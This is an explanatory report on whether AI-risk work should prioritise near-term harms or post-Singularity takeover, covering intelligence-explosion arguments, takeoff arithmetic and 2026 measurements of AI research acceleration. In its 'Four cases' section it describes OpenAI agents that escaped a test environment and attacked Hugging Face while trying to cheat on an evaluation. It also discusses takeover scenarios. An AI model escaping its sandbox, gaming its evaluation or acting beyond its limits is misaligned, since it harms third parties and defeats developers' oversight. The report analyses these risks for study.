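# Harms before and after the Singularity: which should come first in work on AI risk?

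## What is the Singularity, and why does it divide the debate?

The Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to predict or control. Its proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each generation speeds up the next. For decades the idea appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, but in 2026 it reached the business press. In July Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the Singularity had arrived, days after his company's technology had hacked another firm on its own (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, lectured to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Clark (2026) printed the speech in *Import AI 477*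 and called it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". A month later Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, attributed much the same view to Silicon Valley's leaders in general. Whether they are right depends largely on how they define the Singularity.

Writers on AI risk use the Singularity to divide harms by when they occur. The earlier harms are fading skills, manipulated beliefs, dependence on chatbots, and lost work, which people suffer while AI is still under ordinary human direction. The later harms are extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Writers disagree about which group of harms should get the next researcher or the next million dollars. They often misunderstand one another because the meaning of "Singularity" has changed several times since 1958.

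### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The first known use of "singularity" in this sense is in a memorial essay, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend, a mathematician and pioneer of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology. Humanity seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which life could not continue in its familiar form. The term comes from mathematics, where a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, near an essential singularity. Ulam does not mention intelligent machines. Just before this passage, he records a different worry of von Neumann's, that people might stop caring about science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future".

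The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant able to far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations drop this condition, but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, kept it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

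Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, gave the idea its name and its pessimistic tone. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity. He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, which on its own would bring only a glut of riches. Vinge saw several routes to a superhuman mind, including computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought human extinction was possible, and was not sure it was the most frightening possibility. He also thought prevention was hopeless, because any country that banned the work would give another the advantage.

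Vinge's essay contains something like the two sides of the present dispute. One symptom he expected on the way to the Singularity was that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until there was true technological unemployment. He treated job loss as a sign that the Singularity was approaching and did not suggest that it might deserve attention for its own sake. He thought people could influence the Singularity only by setting its initial conditions, and he admitted that, as with starting an avalanche, it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

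The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a much more cheerful version of the idea. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the Singularity as a future period, rather than a single moment, in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it permanently transforms human life. He based this on exponential growth across technology as a whole, which he illustrated with a lake where lily pads keep doubling. The owner sees less than one percent of the water covered, goes on holiday, and returns after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Kurzweil said that growth rates would remain finite and that the change would look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced themselves. He expected most people to enhance themselves, because humans and machines would merge. That leaves less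 room for fear of losing control to machines, since the machines would be partly us.

Kurzweil predicted the Singularity for 2045, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. The date is less firm than it sounds. AI Impacts reconstructed his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found that he combined an extrapolation of hardware prices (a thousand dollars buying about 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s) with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society.

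### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Good's argument fits in a paragraph, which makes it hard to see where to push. The philosopher David Chalmers took it apart so that opponents would have to say which piece they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

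1. People will create AI within centuries, unless something defeats the process.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
4. So, unless something defeats the process, there will be AI++.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. He was being deliberately cautious when he wrote "centuries". He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Sixteen years later, Clark described AI systems working at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously.

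The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers asks for an *extendible* method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level minds but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Machine learning looks far more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

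The third premise expresses Good's idea of runaway improvement. If the first system more intelligent than its human designers exceeds them by an amount δ, and each system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough steps will reach superintelligence. This works only if gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis and identified it as the most crucial one in the argument. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation improves on the last, but even an endless series of these gains produces a system only about 21% more intelligent than the first, so there is no explosion, however fast the steps come.

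Chalmers doubted that returns would shrink like this. He noted that small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences in what they design. His example was that Turing could design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. The comparison is suggestive, but it is between individuals of a single species, so it is weak evidence about the thirtieth generation of a machine.

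He acknowledged that his argument was more vulnerable on the question of what "intelligence" measures. For any scale on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. So he restated the argument without the word. It then needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and a correlation between that capacity and the things people care about. He thought scientific ability was more likely than happiness to rise with such a capacity, and he had doubts about wisdom too. An explosion in programming skill might leave other abilities far behind.

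Chalmers allowed that disasters or shortages of resources could stop the process, but he thought motives were the more likely obstacle. People or machines might lose the desire to continue, or might actively prevent the work. Vinge, by contrast, had seen no chance of prevention.

### How long would the loop take?

Chalmers's "within decades" is loose, and the disagreement about priorities turns partly on speed. A small calculation helps. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build and each later generation takes a fraction *q* of the time before it. The total for all generations is

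12 + 12*q* + 12*q*² + … = 12 / (1 − *q*) months,

as long as *q* is below 1. With *q* = 1/2 the generations take 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, and the sum is 24 months. Yudkowsky's 1996 version, which Chalmers quotes, is the same series for computing speed with a first step of two years, so it runs out after four. When *q* is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit.

Infinitely many generations are unnecessary and physically impossible, so a hundredfold gain in ability is a fairer target. If each generation is 10% more able than the last, reaching that target takes 49 generations, as the arithmetic below shows.

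| *q* | Limit of the whole series | Time for 49 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | just under 24 months |
| 0.9 | 10 years | about 9.9 years |
| 1 | none | 49 years |
| 1.1 | none | about 1,060 years |

Raising *q* from 0.9 to 1.1 lengthens the wait from a decade to a millennium. So superintelligence is still possible when *q* is 1 or more, but people have time to see it coming. At *q* = 0.5 they have hardly any time, because the first three generations take 21 months and the remaining 46 all arrive in the three months after that.

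One reason *q* could stay high is that problems get harder, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites empirical evidence that feedback could outweigh these diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Such estimates are shaky. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a related forecast on the forum LessWrong, objected that half the inputs to one of its key estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess.

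An obstacle can make every step longer without stopping the steps from getting shorter. In a later analysis of data shortages, Forethought describes AI systems that pass human level and can no longer learn from better human experts, so they must make their own training data. If this makes every generation take 50% longer, the 24 months become 36, but *q* is still one half, so the process still accelerates.

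Scarce computing power is a more serious matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula from economics in which the pace of software progress, *Y*, depends on research labour *L* and computing power *K*. With equal weights on the two it is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If *K* stays at 1, ρ is −0.2, and the number of AI researchers grows without end, the term in *L* shrinks toward zero, leaving (½)^(−5), which is 32. With fixed hardware, then, an unlimited supply of researchers would speed progress up by at most 32 times. That limit is still high, since a generation that took 12 months at the start would take about 11 days. Forethought raises a separate worry in its data analysis, that some software advances help only when developers also train with more computing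 power. The group concedes that if progress ran half as fast without growth in computing power, the effect "could very plausibly block" an explosion in software alone.

Experiments also take time, which greater intelligence may not be able to shorten. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the loops by their delays. The software loop has the shortest delay, the time needed to train a new model, and the chip production loop has the longest, the time needed to build new factories. If every generation includes one month of training that nobody can shorten, and the rest of the time starts at 11 months and halves with each generation, the 49 generations take almost six years instead of two.

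### Three schools, and what each implies for priority

By 2007 people were using "Singularity" for several of these ideas at once. This irritated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sorted the ideas into schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an organisation he founded that later began working on the dangers of advanced AI. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

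The core claim of Kurzweil's school, *accelerating change*, is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, and forecasters can date the arrival of AI with fair precision. The core claim of the *event horizon* school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before. The strong version adds that nobody can predict what such a mind would do without being as smart, just as nobody could predict the next move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, without playing at its level. The core claim of the *intelligence explosion* school, which is that of Good and Yudkowsky himself, is that intelligence makes technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version,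 each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's curves past smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both the event horizon claim, that such predictions are impossible, and the intelligence explosion claim, that progress would depart from those curves. People still confuse these claims. Clark called his Bangkok lecture *Inside the Event Horizon* but used it to tell economists what to expect.

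The choice of school changes what a worried person should do next. In the strongest version of the event horizon view, nobody can foresee anything beyond the arrival of smarter minds, so nobody can tell whether a given preparation for that world would help or hurt. Effort should then go to what people can still see, such as schools, jobs, and the effects of chatbots on the people who use them all day. In an intelligence explosion with *q* near one half, most of the generations pass in the final few months, so people must do any work on control before the loop starts, when there may be little to observe. Accelerating change favors neither priority. If the curves are smooth, harms grow on a rough timetable, and a planner can move money to each harm as it approaches.

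Both of the sharper inferences have a weak point. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still safely bet that it would beat him. Similarly, people who cannot predict what a superior mind would do can still know something about how a contest with it would end, and that is enough to make some preparation sensible. The case for preparing early assumes that what people arrange now will still have an effect dozens of generations later. Vinge hoped it would, but his comparison to an avalanche is not reassuring.

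### The terms, and what "priority" means

In this report, *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every kind of thinking, which is roughly Chalmers's AI++. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it may be sudden or gradual. In the table above, *q* = 0.5 is a fast takeoff and *q* = 0.9 is a slower one. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Irreversible rule by machines would count, even if everyone survived.

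A *pre-Singularity harm* is harm from AI that occurs before any intelligence explosion and does not depend on one. A student who never learns to write because a chatbot does the writing suffers such a harm even if *q* stays above 1 forever. A *post-Singularity scenario* is an outcome that would follow from an explosion, and it may be good or bad. Chalmers's list includes the end of disease and poverty as well as the end of the human race. This distinction is different from the one between existential and other risks, since a war fought with ordinary AI could threaten human survival without an explosion. How cleanly the Singularity divides harms is also disputed.

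Giving a cause *priority* means giving it the next unit of money, talent or political effort. Which cause should get priority is a separate question from which harm is worse or which comes first. Someone who thinks extinction is by far the worst outcome may still fund a study of chatbots in schools, if the study would achieve a lot and one more researcher working on controlling superintelligence would achieve little. Pre-Singularity harms come first in time by definition, but that alone is no reason to give work on them priority.

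El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, shows how easily these questions are confused. He sorts AI risks into two levels. The observable risks are lost jobs, amplified bias and the concentration of power in a few companies; the speculative risks are runaway self-improvement and superintelligence with the wrong goals. He concludes that governments should turn to the observable risks, partly because no system had ever sustained its own improvement. But his evidence ends in November 2025, and by August 2026 Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, was describing a race among companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to automate AI research. El Louadi's ratings of tractability, meaning how far effort can reduce each risk, also complicate his case. He rates job losses high and misaligned superintelligence near zero, which supports his conclusion. But he rates the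 concentration of power low, though he considers it thoroughly documented and already under way, and it is doubtful that more money should go to a harm that effort can barely reduce, however well documented it is.

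## Does the Singularity separate two kinds of harm?

El Louadi's division between observable and speculative risks is a recent version of an older habit. In the 2010s researchers spoke of "near-term" and "long-term" issues in AI, and two camps formed around the words. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared the definitions in circulation and found four separate questions behind them:

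- Capability: does the issue come from today's AI, or from much more advanced systems?
- Impact: do the effects fall on society now, or much further in the future?
- Certainty: do people understand the issue fairly well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher care about effects of every size, or mainly about very large ones?

Any division between the two kinds of harm is a matter of degree, and writers often define each kind by a different criterion. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy work defined near-term issues by date, as those society is already grappling with. It defined long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced. Automated surveillance fits both definitions, since it already exists and better AI would make it much worse.

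Such slips lead people to argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered him with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its being near. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem then, a question of priority that a survey about dates could not settle.

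The two labels also make it easy to overlook the lasting harms of AI that already exists. An unfair algorithm might make an inequality irreversible, and products that collect a lot of data might permanently change what people expect to keep private. These harms come from near-term capabilities but have a long-term impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their research in this area because others had neglected it.

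The Singularity marks a point only on the scale of AI capability. A harm from AI built before that point can be brief or lasting, well or poorly understood, and can hurt few people or many. Writers who sort harms by the Singularity tend to assume that early harms are brief, certain and modest, and that late ones are permanent, speculative and enormous.

### Presentists, futurists and the years between

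Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, named the two camps in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). *Presentists* want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and *futurists* want it to go to the radically transformative AI that may come later. Baum noted that some experts held both views.

He explained each camp by its motives. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence, which was the field's original ambition, and accept that their work may have no practical use for years. Others are motivated by ethics. They argue that all lives count equally, including future ones, and that there may be vastly more future lives, so even a small chance that AI will redirect civilisation outweighs almost any present issue. Presentists mostly prefer to work on real systems and distrust speculation. Some also feared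 losing respectability, because early predictions of human-level machines had failed. Baum found it ironic that the same principle of equality that makes people object to racial bias in software also leads futurists to set that bias aside.

How a presentist should respond to progress in AI depends on their motive. One who thought advanced AI too speculative to study should become more interested as it becomes concrete, but one who believes that the worst-off people alive today have the first claim on help has no such reason to change priorities, however close the Singularity is.

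A two-way split also leaves out the period in between. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, proposed an intermediate period that matters to both presentists and futurists. Presentists who worry about autonomous weapons should care about it because medium-term AI might be able to tell combatants from civilians when near-term AI could not. Futurists should care because people will design the first human-level AI during that period. Baum admitted that the period might instead be a "dead zone", too opaque for presentists and too insignificant for futurists.

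Baum counted six ways to define the periods: by date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. They can place the same AI in very different periods. The US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. If engineers fitted one with the AI of 2020 and never replaced it, just as 1970s floppy disks were left in some nuclear weapon systems, near-term AI would still be in use thirty years later.

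The harms of the middle period come mostly from scale. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, expected surveillance, job automation and military AI to become more disruptive as capabilities gradually rose. They also thought that near-term issues would affect how vulnerable society is to later dangers. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, had already called it a mistake to see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. The legal scholar Edward Parson and colleagues, whom Baum quotes, define medium-term AI as more widely used and more deeply integrated than near-term AI, but still substantially under human control. That is a fair description of 2026, though the events of July require one qualification.

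### Four cases

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was the hack that preceded Altman's announcement of the Singularity. The agents were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents took part and that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI's own technical report described several warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

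The table compares this incident with three other harms on Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions. The placements are rough, and later evidence could change the first two.

| Case | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a chatbot | Today's AI | Starts now, may last for years | It happens; how often is disputed | Varies by person, but very many people use chatbots |
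| Fewer entry-level office jobs | Today's AI or slightly better | Starts now, may shape whole careers | AI's share of the cause is unclear | Serious for those shut out, no threat to survival |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | The most advanced AI of mid-2026 | Immediate | Well documented | Small |
| AI takeover | Far beyond today's AI | Permanent | Speculative | As high as possible |

Only the takeover matches the usual description of a late harm in every column. Chatbot dependence and lost jobs both come from existing AI, but their effects could last for decades, and neither is as certain as the word "observable" suggests. The classification of job loss has also changed. Baum points out that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed wide-scale job loss among long-term issues in 2019. Six years later, El Louadi listed job losses among the observable ones.

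The break-in is harder to reconcile with the view that the Singularity separates two kinds of harm. Every entry in its row fits a near-term issue, but the failure itself, AI agents acting outside the limits their developers had set, is the one futurists fear most. A takeover would be the same failure on a vastly larger scale. The four dimensions don't cover the type of failure. In this case, loss of control caused harm before any intelligence explosion, and the systems involved were still generally under human direction.

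How much this proves depends on what one means by losing control. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task that people had given them. They had not set their own goals or learned to sustain themselves, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson is right that this was far from a takeover, but being limited and reversible does not make it a different kind of failure. It would be more accurate to place only *irreversible* loss of control after the Singularity, and even that assumes that only an intelligence explosion could cause it.

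### Is there a line to cross?

Sorting harms into those before and after the Singularity assumes that it happens at an identifiable time. In a sudden takeoff it would, but in a gradual one there may be no moment that separates work on today's problems from preparation for later ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone noted that beliefs about the pace of progress implicitly shape priorities. People who expect fast or discontinuous progress find preparation urgent, while people who expect slow progress think there is time to solve today's problems first.

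Suppose that AI's ability, on some scale, doubles every four months, and so rises eightfold every year. From any point, the curve looks steep ahead and flat behind, so no point deserves the name "Singularity" more than any other. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, like the generations in Good's loop with *q* at one half. This curve does have a special date, by which infinitely many doublings would be complete, although physical limits would intervene first. Whether the doubling time is shrinking therefore indicates which curve the world is on.

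In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman described progress as a steady curve. He wrote that takeoff had started, that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", because people get used to each wonder and soon demand the next. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

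Altman's own essay gives reasons to doubt that progress will be smooth. He calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and imagines robots that build robots and data centres that build data centres. If researchers could do a decade's work in a month, he says, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". The doubling time would then shrink, and the curve would no longer be gentle. By July 2026 he was saying of the Singularity "This is the moment", which fits poorly with the idea that it happens gradually. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that, in the gentle version, every new capability can count as another sign that the Singularity has arrived. That makes the claim of little use to someone deciding what to fund.

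The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change, for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, whose effects took decades to arrive. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote he gave in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) describes four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users try the products, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric generator until they redesigned the factory around the assembly line, which took forty years.

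Narayanan and Kapoor have made their position more explicitly conditional. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* presented their thesis as a worldview opposed to the superintelligence worldview. They were uneasy about readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was a disappointment, since one product should not change anyone's view of AI's future. By the same reasoning, one alarming break-in should not either. In Seoul, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, perhaps from AI that improves itself. He took companies' plans to build such AI seriously, but denied that it would automatically lead to the rest of the Singularity. He argued that self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate, and that none implies another. A system that tries thousands of small changes to its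 own design and keeps the ones that work has improved itself, but engineers have used that sort of automated search for years. Even a brilliant machine would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Slow adoption also delays only the harms that reach people through adoption, such as lost jobs, and not those that begin inside a laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test, and no employer had to reorganise anything first. So even if Narayanan is right about the economy, AI could spread through workplaces as earlier technologies did and still, in the same year, cause abnormal harms that start in a laboratory.

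### How near was the threshold in late 2026?

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues for a year, the horizon will grow tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

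That is very fast, but it is only weak evidence of a shrinking doubling time. METR's first paper, in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years, with a faster pace among the newest models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the original plot. The drop from seven months to four is a real acceleration, but the further drop to 3.6 could easily be noise. A better training method would produce a single speed-up followed by a steady pace, without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found speed-ups concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. It warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

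Research requires judgement as well as long stretches of checkable work, and the results on judgement conflict. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments on eight open-ended problems typical of leading AI laboratories. Each model directed the same coding agent, which ran the experiments and reported back. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. To reach the same scores, the experts used 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The 95% confidence interval for the computing ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be slight.

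The trend in TasteVal depends on how one measures it. The doubling time for efficiency with computing power fell from 14 months to about three after December 2025, which looks like the start of a runaway curve. But the same models show no break in their final scores, which have a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. This is a concrete case of Chalmers's warning that an explosion on one scale of intelligence may vanish on another. Efficiency is arguably the better guide to the loop, since experiments take a lot of computing power and a model that needs half as many is like doubling the hardware. However, the evidence for the acceleration covers less than a year.

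TasteVal also gives the model its research problem. Models do worse at choosing problems, which is a separate skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the consensus of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for a coin toss. In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. So in the autumn of 2026 a model could often choose the next experiment better than an expert but was a poor judge of which project to begin. A laboratory could still make a lot of progress if a few people chose the projects and models did the rest.

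The most direct evidence about the loop comes from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises what METR found when the company let it investigate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.) Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to the research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing. Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

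In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate into superintelligence. He reasoned that better models clearly supply much more research labour than he had thought. But he was uncertain whether more labour will keep producing more progress when computing power is fixed, because a shortage of computing power may start to slow progress only later.

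Under Forethought's formula for research output, a doubling of research speed is only weak evidence about how much fixed hardware limits further gains. At ρ = −2, unlimited labour on fixed hardware could speed research up by only about 1.4 times, so a doubling counts against a bottleneck that severe if most of it came from AI labour. With the milder bottleneck, which caps the speed-up at 32 times, research at twice the old speed looks almost the same as it would with no cap.

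Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the loop in which AI models help to build their successors is close enough that its speed should be limited. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had been extremely fast since roughly the summer and that companies must slow it so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added principles for legislation, including a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

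A fixed wait matters more as the loop gets faster. In a loop that starts at 12 months with *q* at one half, the sixth generation takes about 11 days, so a 60-day wait would be more than five times as long as the work. Over six generations, the legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would add 12 weeks. The true delay would be smaller, because the company can keep using its older models for research while the new one waits, and rivals the law does not cover would not have to wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) called the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably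 an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

The proposal is evidence of what Amodei, a well-informed insider, believes about how near the threshold is. His colleague Clark had expressed a similar belief in May, writing in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. Both men see data that Anthropic withholds from the public, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work for a company that has an interest in how governments regulate its competitors. Waiting after every new model is also a sensible precaution under great uncertainty, so Amodei could propose it without knowing where the threshold is.

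### What "pre-Singularity" can mean if change is gradual

If the change is gradual, defining a pre-Singularity harm by its date is no longer useful, because nobody could say whether a layoff in 2028 came before or after a transition that has no date. The other half of the definition, that the harm does not depend on an intelligence explosion, still applies. We can test whether a harm meets it by asking whether the harm would still occur if AI stopped improving today but people went on adopting existing models.

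Chatbot dependence would continue even if AI stopped improving, since today's chatbots are enough to cause it. Much of the loss of entry-level work would continue too, and might even grow. Narayanan expects organisations to keep removing the barriers to AI for a couple of decades even if the models don't improve. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face could also recur, because the models that carried it out already exist, though more capable models could do more damage. A takeover would probably not occur, at least if today's systems are as far from being able to sustain themselves as Jackson believes. On this reading, a harm can be partly pre-Singularity, to the extent that it would remain if AI stopped improving.

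Some writers care less about what causes a harm than about who is in charge when it happens. They count a period as pre-Singularity as long as people can still stop or correct the machines, which is close to how Parson and his colleagues marked the end of the medium term. People can lose control in one place and keep it in others, and they can regain it, as OpenAI did in July.

The two readings usually give the same result, but they differ on a future that Narayanan describes, in which AI systems own and run companies and hire and fire people. He thinks this would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government even if the systems did exactly what their designers intended. It might come about through many separate decisions to hand over authority, without an intelligence explosion. It would be a pre-Singularity harm by its cause, though the people living under it might reasonably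 feel that the Singularity had already happened.

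## Why might human minds be at risk before the Singularity?

If AI systems ever run companies and hire and fire people, the handover will probably have begun with small conveniences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described such a process in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, a 2015 essay for the online magazine Edge. He compared the Singularity to an urban legend because it combines some scientific plausibility with a deliciously frightening punch line. He thought alarm about it was distracting people from a nearer disaster that needed no further breakthroughs. They were about to give up control of their civilisation to "artificial agents that can't think". His complaint is an early version of the *distraction argument*, the claim that focusing on existential risk from AI takes attention and resources from present harms.

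Other writers have argued that AI can damage people's thinking and social lives long before it surpasses human intelligence. They disagree about what is most at risk: skills, self-control, trust between people, or the freedom to think.

### Sensible steps toward dependence

Dennett called the process insidious because each step "makes good local sense". Few people do long sums on paper when they have a calculator, or memorise a train timetable that a phone can show. This is *cognitive offloading*, handing a mental task to a tool. Dennett expected people to hand over much weightier tasks for the same reason. He argued that if a diagnostic system such as IBM's Watson turned out to be more reliable than human experts, doctors would be morally obliged to use it, and a doctor who defied it would invite a malpractice suit. He thought that law and even science done by people might survive only as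 crafts, like hand-knitting sweaters.

Some arithmetic shows why such an offer is hard to refuse, and why refusing gets harder. Suppose that a diagnosis is either yes or no, that the machine is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they disagree about 14 times, and the machine is right in 9.5 of those, or 68%, so a doctor who always defers does better than one who always overrules. If deferring leaves the doctor out of practice and their accuracy falls to 80%, they disagree 23 times and the machine is right in 19 of those, or 83%, which makes deferring even more sensible.

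Dennett saw nothing wrong with delegating the drudgery of thought to machines if people met two conditions. They must not delude themselves about what the machines understand, and they must somehow keep their own skills from atrophying. He thought the first condition very hard to meet, because people have overestimated what machines understand ever since Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program. People who failed the second would be helpless whenever the machines shut down. He thought an internet crash, for example, could cause enough panic to destroy society in a few days.

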